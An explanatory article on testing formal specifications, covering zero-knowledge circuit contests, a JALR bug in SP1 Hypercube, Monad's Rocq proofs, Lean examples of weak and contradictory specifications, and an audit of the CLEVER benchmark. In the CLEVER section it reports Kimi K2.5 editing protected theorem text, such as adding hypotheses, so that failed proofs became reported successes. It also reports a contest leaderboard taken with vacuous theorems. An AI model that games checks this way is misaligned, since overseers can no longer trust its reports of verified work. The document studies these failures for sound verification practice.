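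A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they know numbers satisfying certain equations without revealing the numbers. Developers call the set of equations a circuit. In July 2026, the security firm zkSecurity opened a contest to write the most efficient circuits for given tasks and required a Lean proof with every entry.

The contest in *zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) requires both soundness and completeness. Soundness means that any numbers satisfying the equations also satisfy the specification. The paper explains that soundness alone is not enough, because the single equation 1 = 0 has no solutions and is therefore sound for every specification. It is also extremely small. Completeness rules it out by requiring that, for every permitted input, some numbers satisfy the equations.

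A short news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, reports that QED Audit took over the contest's leaderboard through a loophole. It suggests that the entries made the hypotheses of the required theorems false, but says this explanation may not be exactly right. If the explanation is right, requiring completeness did not help, because the completeness theorems were vacuous too.

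The lack of a completeness theorem mattered in SP1 Hypercube, which produces zero-knowledge proofs that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025, its developer Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 processor instructions in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a fault in one of them, JALR, which adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. RISC-V requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to 0. SP1 omits this step and requires the sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1,001, a RISC-V processor jumps to address 1,000, but SP1 cannot produce a proof.

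The theorem about JALR applies only when the sum is a multiple of 4. The last binary digit is then already 0, so the omitted step makes no difference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any input that SP1 handles wrongly.

According to a comment in the source code, the hypothesis could be proved from the circuit's equations in a newer version. This proof would make the theorem look stronger but would not reveal the bug. The theorem is about soundness, so it covers only inputs the equations accept, and they reject 1,001. Trying to prove completeness would have revealed the bug.

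Ordinary testing revealed the error. SP1 passed 62 of 64 standard RISC-V tests and failed the ones for JALR and an instruction it had never implemented. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be limited, because compilers almost never produce jumps that trigger the error.

### A proved model and a different program

Category Labs works on the Monad blockchain, which accepts transactions before it has finished executing the previous few blocks. Monad may therefore accept a transaction from Alice based on an old balance, when she has already spent the money. To ensure that she can still pay the transaction fee, Monad generally reserves 10 MON, its currency, in her account. In July 2025, the company spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

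The proof was about a model of the rules, and the C++ program that implemented them had a bug. Monad executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances. If a provisional balance turns out to be wrong, Monad repeats the transactions that relied on it. But the new code that checked the reserve read a provisional balance without recording that it relied on the exact amount. As a result, Monad did not repeat a check it should have repeated, a transaction could not pay its fee, and a computer on the test network crashed. The company fixed the bug long before the public launch.

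Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, and says this proof would have caught the bug. The result still depends on seven assumptions about how transactions change accounts, and the Rust code that accepts transactions in Monad has no such proof yet.

Proofs about real code also depend on the tool that translates the code into the proof assistant's language. Category Labs chose a tool that copies the structure of the C++ code into Rocq almost unchanged, because a simple translation is easier to trust. Cryspen's tool, hax, translates Rust into F\* in 35 phases. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) identifies three classes of differences in meaning between the original code and the result.

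The theorem about fees also left out a needed property. A blockchain that rejected every transaction would satisfy the theorem. An internal review found that Monad cancelled some transactions unnecessarily. Category Labs says it could have avoided this by also proving that Monad cancels a transaction only if a later transaction might otherwise be unable to pay its fee.

### What the proofs prevented

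Work on Monad's proofs exposed several errors before they caused damage. The first design checked only the balance of the account that sent a transaction. But in some circumstances, a transaction sent by Bob could spend the money in Alice's account and leave her unable to pay a fee. The company found this error while building the model in Rocq, before anyone had written the program. It also found a timing mistake in a proposal to let users choose their own reserve, again before implementation.

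The proofs about C++ code revealed a more obscure error. A function used a pointer to one array to read the array next to it in memory. The C++ standard leaves this behaviour undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens. In a small example that Category Labs wrote, a program set a value in the second array to 123, then overwrote it with 0 through a pointer to the first. The compiled program still returned 123. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the error in the real function, even when Category Labs asked it to look for undefined behaviour.

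HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to develop, has the longest record. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified F\*, and Firefox and Linux use some of it. Bhargavan reports that in nine years they twice found mistakes in the specifications, and that bugs were more common in the supporting C code, which has only 1,800 lines. Bhargavan has an interest in the method's success, but the code has also had years of outside review and testing.

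In a 2011 study of C compilers, which Gopinathan cites, random testing similarly found bugs in the unverified part of CompCert that reads the source code, but none in the verified optimisations.

A failed proof can catch an error before a program is released. Before opening its contest, zkSecurity asked AI models to make a circuit for the hash function SHA-256 more efficient. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen report that the AI sometimes tried an optimisation that would have made the circuit unsound, but abandoned it because it could not prove that the changed circuit met the specification.

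## How to test a specification before trusting a proof of it

A proof attempt exposes a faulty program only if the specification is right. People can test the specification separately, often before anyone has written the program. Suppose the requirement is to return the maximum of a list of natural numbers. Here are two ways to specify the result m for a list l:

```lean
abbrev AtLeastAll (l : List Nat) (m : Nat) : Prop :=
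  ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m

abbrev IsLargest (l : List Nat) (m : Nat) : Prop :=
  m ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m
```

`AtLeastAll` requires m to be at least as large as every element. For [3, 7, 2] it accepts 7 but also 100, and a program that returns the sum of the elements would meet this specification for every list. `IsLargest` also requires m to be in the list, which rules out 100. But the empty list has no elements, so `IsLargest` accepts no result for it, and no program that returns a number for every list can meet `IsLargest`.

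The table shows which tests find these two faults. The second column lists the premises each test bears on: that the definitions mean what readers think (2), that the formal statement means the same as the informal claim (4), and that the assumptions hold in the domain (5).

| Test | Premises | Finds that `AtLeastAll` accepts 100? | Finds that `IsLargest` accepts nothing for []? |
|---|---|---|---|
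| Exhibit an example that meets every condition | 4, 5 | No | Yes, if someone tries [] |
| Run the specification on known cases | 4, 5 | Yes, if the cases include wrong results | Yes, if the cases include [] |
| Search for counterexamples | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the program | 4 | Yes | Yes, because no program passes to begin with |
| Prove expected consequences | 2, 4 | Yes | No |
| Derive known equivalents | 2, 4 | Yes | Only with some equivalents |
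| Write another specification and compare | 2, 4 | Yes, unless it has the same fault | Yes, unless it has the same fault |
| Have an expert read it | 2, 4, 5 | Probably | Perhaps |

None of these tests shows whether the checker is sound. Comparison tools like the one used on the Riemann proof check premise 3, that the theorem proved is the one announced.

### Examples and known cases

An example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that a theorem is not vacuous. Anyone who had looked for a prime equal to 4 would have seen what was wrong with `primes_are_odd`. If the example comes from the domain, such as a list from a company's own records, it is also some evidence for premise 5. But an example cannot show that a specification is too weak, since weak specifications have more examples than strong ones.

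The fault in `IsLargest` becomes dangerous when somebody verifies a larger program before its maximum function and assumes that the function meets `IsLargest`. That assumption is contradictory, so one can then prove anything about the larger program. Any attempt to verify the maximum function itself against `IsLargest` would fail.

Lean can run both specifications on particular cases:

```lean
#eval decide (AtLeastAll [3, 7, 2] 7)    -- true
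#eval decide (AtLeastAll [3, 7, 2] 100)  -- true
#eval decide (IsLargest [3, 7, 2] 100)   -- false
```

To find out whether a specification is too weak, one has to test it on wrong results. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates these automatically by running a program on an input and replacing its output with plausible wrong ones. For a maximum function and the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test pairs the empty list, for which the program returns −1, with 99. A specification like `AtLeastAll`, restricted to nonempty lists, requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so it rejects 3 and accepts the other three wrong outputs. Also requiring the result to be in the list, if the list is nonempty, rules out 14 and 100, but the specification still accepts 99 for the empty list.

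A specification can also be too strict, and either error can occur in the precondition, which defines the valid inputs, or the postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests for all four combinations using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs. These inputs exposed faulty specifications that had passed the site's official tests. The best of six AI systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. A language model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

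Lean cannot run every specification, because a condition on all natural numbers would take infinitely many checks. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore pair each specification with an executable version and prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. They built 3,037 such pairs for problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 pairs, all of which had passed the known test cases and a review by AI judges. In 19 of them, the error was in the original specification, which the tests had never run.

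### Counterexamples and altered programs

A program can also search for counterexamples to a claim about the specification, such as the claim that every list has exactly one acceptable result. For `AtLeastAll`, a search would soon find that 7 and 8 are both acceptable for [3, 7, 2]. For `IsLargest`, it would find the empty list, which has no largest element.

A random search is likely to miss rare faults. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random inputs will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. They discuss testing programs, but the same arithmetic applies to testing specifications. People can improve the odds by always including cases such as the empty list, a list with one element and a list with repeated elements.

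Mutation testing introduces deliberate faults into a correct program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. A maximum function changed to add elements instead of comparing them still meets `AtLeastAll`, which shows that the specification is too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. Amaral examined some of the undetected changes by hand and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code.

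Some changes to a program go undetected because they don't affect its result, not because the specification is faulty. Suppose a program finds the maximum of a list by scanning it and replacing the current maximum whenever the next element is at least as large. Replacing it only when the next element is strictly larger gives the same result, so the specification should accept both versions. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out that changing outputs instead of programs can also cause false alarms. If the requirement is to return a position of the maximum, then 0 and 2 are both correct for [7, 3, 7], and a test that treats 2 as wrong will report a nonexistent fault.

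The verifier can also reject an altered program for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a Java function that swaps upper and lower case. With an AI-written specification that had serious gaps, the verifier rejected 36 per cent of the altered programs, compared with 94 per cent with an exact specification. But with an empty specification, which any output satisfies, it still rejected 9 per cent, because it could not prove a routine range check in one altered program. The problem is worse in Lean, where the old proof may fail for the altered program even if the theorem is still true.

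One can also alter the theorem by deleting a hypothesis. If the proof still works, the hypothesis was unnecessary or the conclusion is weaker than intended. The version of the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers would have failed this test, since its proof needs neither compactness nor continuity.

### Consequences and equivalents

Programmers who call a maximum function rely on its specification, so another test is to try to prove what they will need. Huang and colleagues observe that a caller cannot prove from a specification like `AtLeastAll` that the result is an element of the list. With `IsLargest`, this is immediate, and one can also prove that a list has at most one acceptable result:

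```lean
theorem largest_unique {l : List Nat} {m n : Nat}
    (hm : IsLargest l m) (hn : IsLargest l n) : m = n :=
  Nat.le_antisymm (hn.2 m hm.1) (hm.2 n hn.1)
```

Suppose a specification of a list's maximum requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. One test is to prove that at most one result qualifies. If m and n both qualify, each is in the list and so is at most as large as the other, which makes them equal. The proof holds trivially for the empty list, because nothing qualifies. Contradictory conditions imply everything, so they pass any test that consists of proving a consequence of the specification. One therefore also has to prove that a qualifying result exists for every nonempty list. A specification that passes both tests could still describe the wrong function. For example, one that mistakenly described the minimum would pass, because a nonempty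 list also has exactly one smallest element.

Proving a specification equivalent to a known condition is a stronger test, because it covers the specification's whole meaning. The maximum of a list is the last entry after sorting, so one can try to prove that m satisfies `IsLargest` exactly when m is the last entry of the list that Lean's library sorting function returns. This equivalence holds for every list, including the empty one, where no m satisfies either condition, so the test confirms the definition without revealing the fault.

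The maximum of a list can also be defined as the smallest natural number that is at least as large as every element. For the empty list, every natural number qualifies, so the smallest is 0. An attempt to prove this definition equivalent to `IsLargest` would fail only for the empty list. The failure would show that the requirement is incomplete, because "the maximum of a list" does not specify what to return when there are no elements. The customer might want 0, an error message or a guarantee that the list is never empty.

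When no standard equivalent exists, someone can write a second specification from the original requirement and try to prove that the two agree. This works only if the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake, and asking one AI model repeatedly is a poor way to get such specifications. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to specify a function that returns the last position where an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The most common answer, given 8 times, allowed the function to return −1 for any list. The correct specification appeared only 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

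Dai and colleagues instead build two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the same specification must have a different structure in each. The model writes a specification in both languages, and the method accepts it only if an automatic solver proves the two versions equivalent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accepted specifications that allowed all the known correct outputs rejected 96.2 per cent of buggy programs, compared with 78.3 per cent for those from the best alternative method. The improvement depended on the difference in structure, as using two languages was not enough by itself.

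### CLEVER and its faulty answer key

*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark that uses equivalence to grade specifications. It contains 161 short programming problems with descriptions in English. For each one, an AI system has to:

1. write a Lean specification;
2. prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification, which a person wrote and which the system does not see while writing its own;
3. write a program;
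4. prove that the program meets the reference specification.

In the original tests, the best systems completed the first two steps for 3 problems and all four for only 1. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer systems that had more time and better tools:

| System | Specification proved equivalent | All four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
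| GPT-5.4 | 60 of 161 | 56 of 161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 of 161 | 35 of 161 |

These scores greatly understate what the systems could do. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Four problems, including one of these 80, were impossible for other reasons; one of the four required a proof of the Collatz conjecture. After the faulty references and impossible problems were excluded, 78 problems remained, and GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of them.

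In 21 references, the author had misinterpreted the English description. The most common mistake in the use of Lean itself, which affected 15 references, was to join a condition to a requirement with "and" instead of "if … then". For the maximum, the intended specification might be "if l is not empty, then m is its largest element". With "and", the specification requires every list to be nonempty, so no program can meet it.

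GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 both found more flawed references by comparing specifications than by attempting proofs. Neither model contributed to the final verdicts on the references, so their results are independent evidence. The audit counted 81 problems as flawed, including one whose reference relied on a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 identified the reference as faulty in 72 of these when it compared the reference with its own specification, but in only 41 when it tried to prove a program correct against the reference. In 33 cases, it instead wrote a program that met the faulty specification. Kimi found 55 by comparison and 39 by attempting proofs. Earlier random testing by another group had flagged only 18 problems in the benchmark.

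A successful proof is weak evidence that a specification is correct, because the AI system can see the specification while it writes the program and can fit the program to a mistaken requirement, especially one that is too weak. A system that writes its own specification from the English description cannot copy the mistake in this way.

Comparison has drawbacks too. GPT-5.4 wrongly blamed 8 sound references. For 13 problems, the reference was sound, but Claude's specifications expressed a different reasonable reading of the English, so no equivalence proof was possible. CLEVER's equivalence theorem can also be true for the wrong reason. It asks whether a program that meets one specification for every input also meets the other for every input, and this holds automatically if no program can meet either of them:

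```lean
abbrev IsSmallest (l : List Nat) (m : Nat) : Prop :=
  m ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, m ≤ x

theorem largest_iff_smallest (f : List Nat → Nat) :
    (∀ l, IsLargest l (f l)) ↔ (∀ l, IsSmallest l (f l)) :=
  ⟨fun h => absurd (h []).1 (by simp),
   fun h => absurd (h []).1 (by simp)⟩
```

No program can meet either specification for the empty list, so Lean accepts a proof that returning the largest element and returning the smallest are equivalent requirements. Claude proved two theorems of this kind during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program that provably meets each specification, or comparing the specifications separately for each input and output. The second method would reveal the difference, since 7 is the largest element of [3, 7, 2] but not the smallest.

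The audit suggests a better use for CLEVER's method than comparing specifications with a hidden reference. A developer whose specification may be wrong can have an AI system write another and investigate every difference. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, objects that CLEVER's method has little practical value, because a developer who already has a correct specification does not need another. That objection applies to the hidden reference, but not to a specification that may be wrong.

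### When one AI writes the program, the specification and the proof

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, in which AI agents study existing code, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. On three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

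The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems. A developer can confirm a bug by running the program, whether or not the specification that led to its discovery was good. The theorems are useful only if they express something the developers need, and many of them could be as weak as `AtLeastAll`.

An AI system that writes both the program and its specification can also make the same mistake in both. Suppose a weather station records 999 whenever its thermometer fails, and somebody asks an AI system for the day's maximum temperature. For the readings [3, 7, 999], the answer should be 7. If the system does not know about the code 999, it may write a program that returns the largest number, specify the result with `IsLargest` and prove that the two match. The specification passes nearly every test. It can be satisfied, it never allows two different results for the same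 readings, and it is equivalent to taking the last entry of the sorted list. These tests miss the mistake because everything they compare rests on the same misunderstanding. Checking the specification against a case from the station's records whose correct answer is already known would expose it.

Shared misunderstandings also occur in practice. Wang and colleagues had experts review 300 of their problems that had already passed the tests and the AI judges' review, and the experts found errors in 21. In 9 problems, the specification and its executable version contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it. Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed only one further error.

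The risk is greater when the system derives a specification from existing code. Suppose a bug makes a maximum function skip the last element, so it returns 7 for [3, 7, 9]. Huang and colleagues' method treats a program's actual output as correct, so it could list 9 as a wrong answer and reward a specification that excludes it. They acknowledge that their measure assesses how closely a specification describes the program, not whether it captures what the programmer intended.

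An AI system may also change a specification to make the proof easier. In the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it had been told to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes, until Sosso and colleagues added a program that restored the original text. Wang and colleagues prevent such edits by generating the specification before the program and locking it once it has passed the tests. Locking does not fix mistakes already in the specification. Known cases written by a person who understands the requirement, rather than by the AI system, offer better protection against those.

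### Reading the specification instead of the code

Advocates of verification often argue that people can read a short specification instead of a long program. This saves reading when a simple requirement needs a complicated program. The specification of a sorting function fits on one line, while a fast sorting program may take dozens. Readers can also skip the proofs, whose median length was about 160 lines for Wang and colleagues' test problems. For the maximum, reading the specification saves nothing, because a Lean programmer can write the function as `l.foldl max 0`, which is shorter than `IsLargest` and shows immediately that the result for the empty list is 0.

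A line of a specification can take longer to read than a line of code, because small differences matter. For example, `∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m ∧ m ∈ l` contains the same two clauses as `IsLargest` in the opposite order. Without parentheses, Lean applies "for every x in l" to both, so the empty list satisfies the condition for any m. Mistakes about how Lean groups symbols affected 12 of CLEVER's references, all written by people. A reader also has to understand every definition that the specification uses, including any junk values.

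A reader who expects a specification to describe a maximum may overlook a missing clause. Back-translation avoids this problem by having somebody who has not seen the requirement put the formal statement back into ordinary language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with AI models on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, many of them deliberately altered. All 182 faulty pairs in the Dafny part had passed verification.

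For Lean, back-translation had an accuracy of about 87.9 per cent when faithful and unfaithful statements were weighted equally as groups. A single model that compared the requirement directly with the formal statement, using the same list of possible errors, scored 83.2 per cent. Back-translation did better because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 11.6 per cent of the unfaithful statements, compared with 4.1 per cent for the single model. It also brought no clear benefit when a stronger model did the comparison. Where an unnoticed fault in a specification would do serious harm, it seems sensible to use both methods and have a person examine everything that either one flags.

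Kleppmann argues that people have traditionally been reluctant to use proofs because, for most systems, proofs cost more than the bugs they would have prevented, partly since users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI has made proofs cheaper. In the CLEVER audit, a typical attempt by Claude to write a specification or a program cost 25 cents, and a typical attempt at a proof cost $1.17. Having an expert read the specification for ten minutes at $60 an hour costs $10, several times as much as all of Claude's work.

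If a developer replaces the program with a faster one, an AI system has to find a new proof, but nobody has to reread the specification unless the requirement has changed. The choice of reader matters, because a Lean expert could confirm that `IsLargest` describes the largest element of a nonempty list, but someone from the weather station would have to point out that 999 is not a temperature.
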